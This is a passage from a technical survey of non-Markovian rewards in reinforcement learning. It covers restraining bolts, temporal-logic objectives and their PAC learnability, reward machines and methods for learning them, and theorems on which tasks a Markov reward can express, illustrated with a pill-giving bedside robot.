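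The robot needs the nodes as well as the bolt's rewards. With the rewards alone, it could not act differently before and after serving a guest, and would be no better off than the pill robot without its bit.

A bolt can also handle the nurse's untraced pill, which the robot could not detect by itself. Suppose a sensor on the medicine cupboard signals the bolt when the nurse takes out a pill for the patient. If this happens before the robot arrives, the automaton is already in node 1 and the robot waits. Otherwise, the automaton is in node 0 and the robot gives the pill. The robot earns the full 1 − q without ever observing the cupboard, but this works only if something detects the event. The bolt must stay attached after training because the learned policy takes the node as an input.

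De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in simulation:

- In the video game Breakout, the agent saw only the paddle and the ball. The bolt saw the bricks and rewarded the agent for clearing the columns from left to right. Two agents learned this under the same bolt, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire.
- In Sapientino, a children's game, a robot on a 5 × 7 grid knew its position and heading but not the colours of the cells. It learned to visit cells of matching colours in a set order.
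- At a party with two guests, the waiter learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation.

The training time for each problem was set long enough to guarantee a policy that obeyed the restraining bolt, so the tests show that these tasks can be learned, but not how long a new one would take to learn.

The proof of the theorem also drops the bolt's hidden features from the transition probabilities, on the grounds that the next node depends only on the present node and the features' next values. This step is valid only if the hidden features add nothing to what the robot can predict from its own state, the node and its action. It can fail because the features' present values may help to predict their next ones. In the party test, people sat in fixed, known places, so the waiter could learn from a seat's position what to serve there. If a minor and an adult swapped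 seats between evenings, beer would be forbidden at a given seat only on some evenings, and the node would change only after the waiter had served the beer.

Even when the theorem applies, the agent may break the bolt's rules during and after training. The bolt works through rewards, which the designer has to scale against the rewards from the agent's ordinary task. A formula may also be impossible to satisfy. Verifying that a learned policy obeys the bolt would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which the method otherwise does not need.

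### Operators that expire

LTL creates a different difficulty for a learner when a task has no end. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions, each with its own probability f of leaving that state at every step. "Always good" is true with probability 1 if f is 0, but with probability 0 if f is one in a million, because the agent will eventually leave. An agent that has never seen either action fail cannot tell these cases apart after any fixed number of trials, even though one action may satisfy the task and the other may be certain to fail eventually.

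Geometric LTL gives each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. With a probability of 0.1, "always good" means "good for a random period that lasts ten steps on average", and "eventually goal" means "goal before a random deadline". If "good" fails with probability f at each step, the probability of satisfying "always good" is about 0.1/(0.1 + f). With f at 0.001, this is 0.99, close to the value of 1 for a perfect action, so a small error in estimating f has little effect. The formula compiles into a small process that moves at random between "still running", "accepted" and "rejected", and the agent earns a reward of +1 on acceptance. The process does not need to track elapsed time, because the random deadline is equally likely to arrive at every step.

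Random deadlines change the task, however, because they favor faster routes. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal but takes 20 steps, while a risky one takes five steps and works half the time. Under ordinary LTL, "eventually goal" has probability 1 on the safe route and 1/2 on the risky one. With an expiry probability of 0.1 per step, these probabilities fall to about 0.12 and 0.30, so the agent takes the risky route.

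The "never again" ban also expires, so a robot that gives a second pill after it expires has not violated the formula. The ban has a one in ten chance of ending at the first step. If the robot acts once an hour and the designer wants the ban to last at least a week with probability 0.99, the expiry probability must be about 1 in 17,000 per hour, which makes the average ban nearly two years long. The lower the expiry probability, the more accurately the agent has to estimate the environment.

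### What finite experience can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined exactly which LTL tasks have this trouble. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

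They proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Given now and at the next step" is finitary. "Eventually given" and "always not given" are not, because a run without a pill so far may still contain one later.

Two environments illustrate the negative half of the theorem. Each has a start state, a goal and a trap, and two actions, red and blue. In one environment, red moves the agent from the start to the goal with probability p, and blue moves it from the start to the trap with probability p. In the other, the colours are reversed. If an action doesn't move the agent, it stays at the start and can try again. The task is "eventually goal". An agent that knows the right colour succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

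Until the agent sees a move out of the start state, its data are equally likely in both environments. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, because every move that reaches the goal in one reaches the trap in the other, so no policy can be within, say, 0.1 of perfect in both. The chance of seeing no move out of the start state in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, so any algorithm that meets the standard in both environments needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

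The same argument works for every other formula that is not finitary. Any such formula has a run whose verdict can still be reversed however many times the same loop has repeated. Yang and colleagues put that loop at the start state and label the other states so that the formula is true exactly when the agent reaches the goal. They also tested 15 combinations of published reward schemes and learning algorithms, and the combinations needed more samples as p fell.

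Under the theorem, nobody can guarantee success after a known number of samples without knowing more about the environment, though an agent may still succeed in a particular environment. Either a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities or a deadline in the task would be enough for a guarantee. "Give exactly one pill in the next eight hours, and none for the rest of that time" is finitary if each step lasts an hour. Evidence about the person has a similar limit. Someone who wants no second pill ever and someone who wants none for 1,000 steps would approve of the same first 900 steps, so no method of inferring formulas from demonstrations could use records of that length to tell them apart.

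### Turning a formula into discounted rewards

Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees, so a natural response is to translate the formula into rewards and learn from those. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked when such a translation is faithful. The translation can depend on the states, actions and labels, but not on the transition probabilities. It is faithful if, for any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula.

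In general, no discounted reward can guarantee that the optimal policy is the one most likely to satisfy "eventually goal", even if the reward depends on the whole history. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. A slow route leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. The formula favours the slow route because it is certain to succeed eventually. But with a reward of +1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the slow route's expected discounted reward is only about 0.09, compared with 0.9 for the fast route.

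Rewarding the agent for waiting does not fix this, because the waiting state may have no exit, and waiting must then score less than reaching the goal. Discounting makes only a limited number of steps matter, and over those steps a state with a sufficiently unlikely exit looks almost the same as one with no exit. For any reward the designer chooses, the wrong route therefore scores higher under some transition probabilities. More memory does not help, because the problem comes from how the agent adds up its rewards.

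Long-run average rewards avoid this problem. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it first reaches the goal, its average tends to 1 however late it arrives, so the expected average equals the probability of success. Alur and colleagues achieved this in every environment with a two-node reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards. But they proved that no single reward machine with average rewards works in every environment for the task "infinitely often b", because b can occur infinitely often and yet so rarely that it hardly affects the average. They left open whether a machine designed for one environment's states, actions and labels could work.

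Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, gave a sufficient condition for an objective of any kind, not just a formula, to be learnable. An objective assigns a score to every infinite run. It is learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They also proved that any objective a program can calculate to any desired accuracy meets this condition. Discounted reward machines and geometric LTL both meet it. In the pill example, with rewards between −5 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after step 46 changes the total by less than half a point.

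An objective can fail the test and still be learnable. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that scores every run 1 except abaabaaab and so on, which scores 0. No environment with finitely many states can produce that run with positive probability, so every policy is optimal and the objective is trivially learnable.

"Learnable" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2021 theorem because the number of samples need not be polynomial. The proof's general algorithm treats every history up to the horizon as a separate state. The bedside robot has one state and two actions, so a horizon of 46 steps gives 2⁴⁶ complete histories, or about 70 trillion. The automaton reduces them to three nodes. Passing the test guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but a learner still needs a compact memory to make that number practical.

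### Rewards before the task is finished

Even a learnable task can take a very long time to learn if the agent gets no reward until it has satisfied the whole formula. De Giacomo and colleagues addressed this by giving part of the reward early, as the agent made progress through the automaton. This helps only when the agent moves to a new node in the automaton. A robot crossing a 20-metre ward to reach a bedside, for example, stays in the same node until it arrives.

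*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, from 2025, uses monitors based on a quantitative version of LTLf to give agents more frequent rewards. Propositions have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. In the usual version of this kind of logic, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "eventually" takes the highest degree reached during the run. If "at the bedside" has degree 1 minus the distance divided by 20 metres, a robot five metres away has reached 0.75, where ordinary LTLf would still give 0. In the paper's experiments, the quantitative monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments they led to greater task completion and faster learning.

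Degrees of satisfaction bring back some of the numbers that temporal logic was meant to remove. Someone has to decide that five metres from the bed counts as 0.75, and the scale will differ in another ward. Combining degrees can also hide progress. If the task is "eventually at the bedside and eventually holding the pill", and the robot's best degree for holding the pill is 0.2, then moving closer to the bed, from ten metres to five, leaves the whole formula's degree at 0.2.

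## Reward machines, 2018 to 2026

In methods based on temporal logic, the designer writes formulas, compiles them into automata and attaches a reward to each formula. A reward machine holds both the memory and the rewards in one automaton. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reward Machines* that there is little reason to hide this automaton from the learner, because someone has to program the reward function anyway and an agent that can see the program can learn faster than one that only receives the rewards. The group first proposed reward machines in 2018, and the 2020 paper gives a simpler definition and new learning methods.

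### The pill task in two nodes

A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of nodes, U;
- an initial node, u₀;
- a set of terminal nodes, F, which end the task and may be empty;
- a transition function, δᵤ, which gives the next node from the current node and the propositions that are true at this step;
- an output function, δᵣ, which assigns each node in U a reward function over the current state, action and next state.

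In a simple reward machine, the output is a number that depends on the node and the true propositions. A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. L(s, a, s′) is the set of propositions that are true when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′.

The pill task needs one proposition, "given", two nodes and no terminal nodes:

| Node | Pills so far | If "given" is true | If "given" is false |
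|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | none | reward +1, go to node 1 | reward 0, stay |
| 1 | one or more | reward −5, stay | reward 0, stay |

These rewards match the person's values for every plan. The LTLf version needed three nodes and a second formula to do the same, because it assigned rewards only to complete runs and had to distinguish at the end between runs with one pill and runs with two. The reward machine assigns a reward each time the robot gives a pill, so it only needs to record whether the robot has already given one.

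A reward machine with a single node can represent any Markov reward. A machine with more nodes can give the same transition different rewards after different histories, and the reward is Markov in the product process.

### Learning from a machine the agent can read

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning on the product process. For each state, node and action, the agent stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward from taking a there and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

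The bedside robot has one state, two nodes and two actions, so its table has four entries. If the task has no fixed end and γ = 0.9, the correct values in node 0 are 1 for giving and 0.9 for waiting. In node 1, they are −5 for giving and 0 for waiting. If every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5, the first pill raises the entry for giving in node 0 to 0.5 and moves the robot to node 1. Both entries there are still 0, so the robot can learn that a second pill is bad only by giving one.

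Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with what they call counterfactual experiences. Because the agent has the machine, it can calculate the reward and next node that the same step would have produced from every other node, and it updates the table for all of them. When the robot gives its first pill, it also uses the reward of −5 to update the entry for giving a pill in node 1, which falls to −2.5. The robot now prefers to wait in node 1, although it has never given a second pill.

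These extra updates are valid because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the node. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with the extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But if the medicine cupboard locked after the first pill and the robot's state left out the lock, the robot would wrongly apply what it learned about opening the cupboard in node 0 to node 1.

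Their hierarchical method treats each edge of the reward machine as a subtask. The agent learns a separate policy for each edge, which aims to get from one node to the next as fast as possible, and a higher-level policy that chooses which edge to pursue. This often finds a decent policy quickly, but the agent learns each lower-level policy without regard to what comes afterwards. An agent that has to take coffee to an office will go to the nearest coffee machine, even if a slightly more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

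The last method, automatic reward shaping, adds rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. It calculates v(u), the most discounted reward the agent could earn from node u if it could make any proposition true at will, then adds v(u) − γv(u′) to the reward for each move from u to u′. In the coffee task, delivery earns 1, and stepping on a decoration ends the task with 0. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. With shaping, an agent holding the coffee earns 0.1 for each step on the way, 2 for delivering it and 1 for breaking a decoration. Carrying the coffee forever is also worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent gains nothing by breaking a decoration instead. Shaping adds exactly 1 to the value of every option from that point, which keeps them in the same order.

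Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with plain learning on the product process:

| Test domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | Four errands, such as delivering coffee and mail without breaking decorations | Counterfactual updates soon led to optimal policies; the hierarchical method was faster at first but ended with worse ones |
| Minecraft-like grid | Ten crafting tasks, such as getting wood and iron to make a bridge | The same, with a larger lead over plain learning |
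| Water world | Ten tasks of touching moving coloured balls, mostly in a set order | Counterfactual updates led to the best policies |
| Simulated cheetah, first task | Running back and forth between two points | About 9 laps with counterfactual updates and 6 with the hierarchical method; plain learning did no better than random |
| Simulated cheetah, second task | Reaching a distant point past four markers | The hierarchical method was best; counterfactual updates worked only in some runs |

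Counterfactual updates help little in the second cheetah task because only the last marker earns a large reward, and the extra updates rarely include it. When the cheetah runs laps instead, it often does something on the way to one end of the track that would have earned a reward from another node. The extra updates also take time. When agents learned all ten Minecraft-like tasks together, the average run took 1.3 minutes with plain learning, 49 with counterfactual updates and 62 with the hierarchical method. Shaping helped plain learning and counterfactual updates in the two grids but not in the continuous domains.

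*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) shares experience between nodes in another way. Its algorithm, QR-Max, modifies R-Max, which estimates the transition probabilities and assumes the best possible outcome for any action it has not tried often enough. On a product process, R-Max learns about every action separately for each pair of state and node. QR-Max learns the environment's transitions once for all nodes and learns the machine's transitions separately. With 100 states, four actions, five nodes and 39 trials per action (the number used in the paper), R-Max may need 78,000 trials. QR-Max needs at most 15,600, plus 500 observations of the machine, because each move of a deterministic machine has to be observed only once.

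The number of steps on which QR-Max acts noticeably worse than optimally is provably at most polynomial in the size of the problem. In a maze with two coffee machines, one worth 1 and a more distant one worth 1,000, QR-Max needed about 20,000 steps to match the optimal policy. R-Max needed 82,000, and the 2018 version of the counterfactual method needed 9.9 million because it kept going to the nearer coffee machine. QR-Max doesn't need the reward machine's rules in advance, but it must observe the reward machine's current node at every step.

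### What a finite machine cannot hold

In a reward machine, the past can affect the reward only through the machine's current node, which is one of finitely many. Toro Icarte and colleagues express this limit using regular expressions. A machine can represent a reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions matches the history, and it cannot count how many times the agent has visited a state.

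A limit on the count removes the problem, but the machine can still need many nodes. If two children each get at most 20 turns, a machine can check whether they have had equally many by tracking the difference, which takes 41 nodes. Storing a measurement can also take many nodes. If a nurse wants to know whether a patient's temperature is higher than on admission, the machine must store the first reading, which takes 71 nodes for readings from 35.0 to 42.0 degrees in steps of a tenth. Any other memory the task requires multiplies that number.

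### Learning the machine from rewards

Often nobody can write the machine down, but a person or a program can score what the agent does. One way to recover the machine comes from Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987, which learns an unknown automaton by choosing input sequences and observing the outputs. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, adapted it to agents that know the environment's transition probabilities but not the rewards. An expert also supplies an average reward per step that a good policy should be able to reach. The algorithm then works as follows:

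1. Choose a sequence of observations whose rewards are still unknown. Plan the actions that should produce it in the fewest expected steps, and keep resetting the environment and trying again until it occurs. Record the rewards in a table.
2. Continue until the table is complete. Each row of the table stands for a history and lists the rewards that follow it. In a complete table, adding one observation to any listed history always gives a row that is already there, and histories with equal rows still have equal rows after the same next observation.
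3. Build a machine with one node for each distinct row.
4. Calculate the best policy for the product of the environment and this machine.
5. If the policy's predicted value is below the expert's figure, the machine must be wrong, so act at random until a reward contradicts it. Otherwise, follow the policy for as long as the rewards agree with the machine.
6. Add any contradicting sequence to the table and return to step 1.

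In the pill task, waiting changes nothing, so the table needs only one column, the reward for the next pill. The reward is +1 after no pills, −5 after one and −5 after two. The last two rows are equal, so the machine has two nodes, and the first attempt is correct. But to fill in the third row, the robot has to give three pills in succession and then reset to a patient who has had none. Rens and colleagues require that the agent can reset the environment at any time, and they leave open how to learn such machines safely where mistakes cause harm.

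If the expert's figure is achievable, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average, with probability 1. This doesn't guarantee that the machine is accurate, because an incorrect machine can stay in use forever if it is wrong only about histories that its best policy never produces.

In three small grid worlds, the algorithm found the correct machines after an average of 835, 6,060 and 850 queries. In two of them, the learned machine had fewer nodes than the one the experimenters had written, because some of the original nodes led to the same future rewards. The algorithm also outperformed a neural network that received counts of its past observations. This was a weak baseline, because the tasks depended on the order of events, which counts leave out.

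Another approach is to search for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards seen so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, builds on such a method. The agent starts with a simple machine and learns a policy from it. When a reward contradicts the machine, the agent adds that episode's labels and rewards to a set of counterexamples. A constraint solver then looks for a one-node machine that fits all the counterexamples, then a two-node machine, and so on until it finds one.

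A pill robot using this method might begin with a one-node machine that gives a reward of +1 for every pill. When the robot gives a second pill and receives −5, the solver finds that the machine needs two nodes. This counterexample does not determine whether waiting leads from node 1 back to node 0. If the solver returns a machine in which it does, the robot will give a pill, wait and give another, and the solver can rule out that machine only after this second surplus dose.

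Both approaches require someone to score the agent's steps, including its mistakes. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the user draws the nodes and transitions and IRL supplies the reward function for each node. Other researchers have tried to recover the whole machine from behaviour, without observing any rewards.

### When the rewards are noisy

People do not always give the same thing the same score, but an ordinary reward machine cannot produce different rewards for the same sequence of labels. Corazza and colleagues therefore let each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. The learner receives a bound, ε, on the noise, and the solver accepts a machine if every observed reward is within ε of the expected one. When a new reward falls outside this range, the algorithm first tries to shift the expected rewards and changes the nodes only if that fails.

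The algorithm learned the optimal policy in both a mining task, where the price of ore varied, and a farming task with a noisy reward for each harvest. An earlier method that assumes exact rewards kept adding nodes to fit the noise until it ran out of time. Another method tried to average out the noise by repeating each episode, but in the farming task the same episode hardly ever occurred again. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

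Corazza and colleagues also proved that their algorithm converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards if any two reward distributions that fit into the same interval of width 2ε have the same average. This condition ensures that noise does not hide differences in expected reward.

The nurse's untraced pill violates this condition. The robot's first pill earns +1 on some days and −5 on others, so ε has to be at least 3, half the difference between those rewards. Every later pill earns −5. A one-node machine that assigns −2 to every pill is within 3 of all these rewards, and the search accepts it because it is the smallest. The robot then has no memory even of its own pills, because an ε large enough to allow for the nurse's pill, which the robot can't detect, also covers the difference in reward between the robot's own first and later pills.

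### Where the propositions come from

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function as taking only the agent's state, action and next state as input. If the state omits an event, two situations that differ only in that event receive the same labels, so the reward machine makes the same transitions in both, however many nodes it has. A restraining bolt avoids this problem by using its own sensors.

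The labels can also be wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors, which they call unrealistic in many real settings, and say it is unclear what the next node should be when a detector sometimes fails. One answer is to keep a probability for each node. Suppose a patient swallows nine out of ten pills that the robot offers, and a camera correctly reports whether the patient swallowed nine times out of ten. The robot offers a pill and the camera reports that the patient did not swallow it. A machine that uses only this label stays in node 0, and the robot offers another pill. But a swallowed pill with a false report (0.9 × 0.1) is as likely as an unswallowed pill with a true report (0.1 × 0.9), so the chance that the patient has had the pill is 1/2. Another swallowed pill would be worth −2 on average, so the robot should wait.

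If a second report is also "not swallowed" and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability that the patient has had the pill falls to 0.1, and swallowing another pill has an expected value of 0.4. But if a shadow that causes an error in the first report would cause the same error in the second, the probability stays at 1/2. A robot that treats the two reports as independent will then give the patient a pill with an expected value of −2. The designer therefore needs to know how errors at different steps are related, as well as the error rate.

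Someone also has to list the propositions, and may leave out the one that matters. Corazza and colleagues point out that the label can instead be the whole transition (state, action and next state). They did this in the farming task, where three states and four actions give at most 36 labels. The search can then find that a step nobody had thought to name triggers a later reward. In a large environment, there are so many possible labels that the learner rarely sees the same one twice.

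*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with conditions on the raw state. For example, a transition might apply when the agent's horizontal position is at least 2 and less than 3. The designer can supply these conditions or only a template, such as "each coordinate lies in some interval", in which case the solver chooses the limits along with the nodes. In the paper's tests, the method performed as well as existing reward-machine methods without needing a labelling function.

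If the designer supplies suitable conditions and the values are stored in a table, the learned machine converges to one that gives the correct rewards on every sequence that can occur. The neural-network version has no such guarantee. Symbolic machines still depend on the agent's state. Their conditions do not include the agent's actions, so the designer would first have to add "has just given a pill" to the bedside robot's state, as with the 1996 planners. Intervals also suit coordinates better than camera images, because no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "the patient looks distressed".

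### Remembering partial observations

A reward machine can also store information that the agent observed earlier but can no longer see. In the "cookie domain", pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red or blue room, and the agent can see it only from inside that room. If the agent finds the blue room empty, it needs to remember this and go to the red one. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) tested their query method on a reward machine that Toro Icarte's group had provided for this task, and the method recovered the machine from the rewards in all ten trials. They also describe that group's earlier method, which collects observations and rewards, searches for the machine that predicts them best, and learns a new one when the predictions fail.

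The ideal result is a perfect reward machine. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) defines this as a machine for which the current observation, node and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. The two-node pill machine meets this definition even when the nurse leaves no trace, because the robot's full history predicts no better.

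Recurrent neural networks carry a list of numbers from step to step, without needing nodes or propositions, and training determines what information those numbers keep. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested five such networks and one without memory, with and without a bonus for exploring. In one task, the agent has to follow an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off, so it must remember which squares were safe. Without a bonus, the networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of attempts. One kind of bonus raised two of them to 56% and 63%, but raised the two most traditional designs only to 17% and 18%. With the same bonus, the network without memory fell from 6% to almost zero.

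The rewards strongly affected what the networks learned. When the agent also earned a reward for each step of progress along the path, one network reached 75% without any bonus. When each step off the path carried a small penalty, every network without a bonus fell to zero, although the best policy had not changed. The agents stopped exploring, so they never learned what to remember. A pill robot with a recurrent network could fail the same way, because it can learn to remember the first pill only by experiencing what happens after a second.

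No approach can recover an event that left nothing in the agent's record. The approaches differ in how they treat events that the state has dropped and events that a detector has misread:

| Approach | Forgotten events | Misread events | Events that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with a given labelling function | Yes, if a proposition names them | No | No |
| Probabilities over nodes | Yes, if a proposition names them | Yes, if the designer knows the error rates and how errors are related | No, but the agent can use their average frequency |
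| Whole transitions as labels | Yes, including events nobody named | No | No |
| Stochastic reward machine | Yes, unless the reward noise hides them | No; it allows for noise only in rewards | No; it treats their effects as noise |
| Symbolic reward machine | Yes, if the state showed them when they happened | No | No |
| Machine learned from partial observations | Yes, if the agent observed them | No, in the cookie test, where all observations were accurate | No |
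| Recurrent network | Yes, if training teaches it to keep them | Not tested by Malegaonkar and colleagues | No |

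## Theorems on what a Markov reward can express, 2021 to 2024

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that ordinary rewards are enough, without automata or temporal logic. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the signal may depend on. From 2021 on, several groups of researchers defined both precisely and proved which goals a Markov reward can express. Their results help distinguish goals that such a reward can express once the agent's state includes memory from goals that it cannot express even then.

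### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and chooses a reward function to make a learning agent, Bob, pursue it. The environment and the discount factor are fixed. Alice's task can take three forms:

- **Acceptable policies.** Every policy in a chosen set must have the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all beat the rest.
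- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies from better to worse and may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under 20.

For each form, some tasks have no Markov reward, and one small example proves all three cases. Bob passes through a left state and then a right state, and chooses action a₁ or a₂ in each. The task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Let l₁ and l₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and r₁ and r₂ the rewards on the right. The returns are:

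| Left, right | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | yes | l₁ + γr₂ |
| a₂, a₁ | yes | l₂ + γr₁ |
| a₁, a₁ | no | l₁ + γr₁ |
| a₂, a₂ | no | l₂ + γr₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to l₁ + l₂ + γ(r₁ + r₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable returns therefore can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and the discount. The pill problem with a clock has the same structure, with the two steps in place of the two states.

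A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent can start in any cell and all four policies are optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell, so an agent that zigzags is also optimal. Adding the direction of the last move to the state would solve the problem.

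### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that there is none. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. "Policy A is better than policy B" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm uses a linear program to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

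For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to compare them with their unacceptable neighbours, which are policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and the last unacceptable policy in that sequence is one of these neighbours. If the neighbours are worse than every acceptable policy, so are the policies that come before them in the sequence.

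The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task's description, but the description can be very large. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies to rank. The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

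To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks. The share of tasks that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher under the looser version of the task. Inexpressible tasks therefore also arise outside specially built examples. But people's wishes are not random sets of policies, so the experiment can't show how often designers will encounter such tasks.

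### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead of policies. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which yield different histories with given probabilities. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
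- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same chance of C does not change this.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if each history h has a utility u(h) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utility can still depend on the history in any way at all. A fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, makes the reward Markov. It compares two futures, A and B, before and after someone puts the same step t in front of both. In terms of utility, it requires

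u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on A or B. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it may not reverse it.

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the single step t, the equation becomes u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Here r(t) is a Markov reward because it depends only on the step t. Conversely, every Markov reward satisfies the axiom. The discount γ(t) may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers more than the usual model with one fixed γ.

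The pill preferences break the fifth axiom if each step records only "give" or "wait". On their own, the futures "give" and "wait" are worth 1 and 0, a difference of 1. After an earlier pill, the complete histories are worth −4 and 1, a difference of −5, so the discount γ(give) would have to be −5. The axiom holds if each step also records whether the robot has already given a pill. The futures to compare are then "give a second pill" and "wait after one pill", which differ by −5 both on their own and after the first pill, so γ = 1.

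The task of choosing each action once fails in the same way, because the better action on the right depends on the action on the left. Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, which requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this task itself, because the acceptable policy and its rival produce exactly the same histories and so could not be separated even with memory.

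The theorem also applies when the designer sees more than the agent does. The preferences and the reward are then both defined over the designer's observations. If the designer saw the nurse give the untraced pill, a correct reward for the robot's next step exists, but the robot cannot know in advance which reward it will get.

### Objectives with different discounts

Sometimes each of several wishes has a Markov reward but their combination does not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

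| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same state and the same rewards, so it plays again and puts work off by another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no rule for combining objectives with arbitrary discounts can guarantee a Markov reward while meeting four conditions. Each objective and the combination must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Two options that rank equally under every objective must rank equally under the combination. The agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow. Every objective must affect the combination.

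The first two conditions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose work and play have equal weights today, and today's agent counts tomorrow's value of work at 0.9 and tomorrow's value of play at 0.5. To agree with today's plan, tomorrow's agent must weight them in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5. But if the weights can't depend on the past, tomorrow's agent weights them equally, which agrees with today's plan only if the discounts are the same.

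The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. The weight of work relative to play then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per step. Play starts out worth 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as much as work, so after one step work is worth more, and the agent works from then on.

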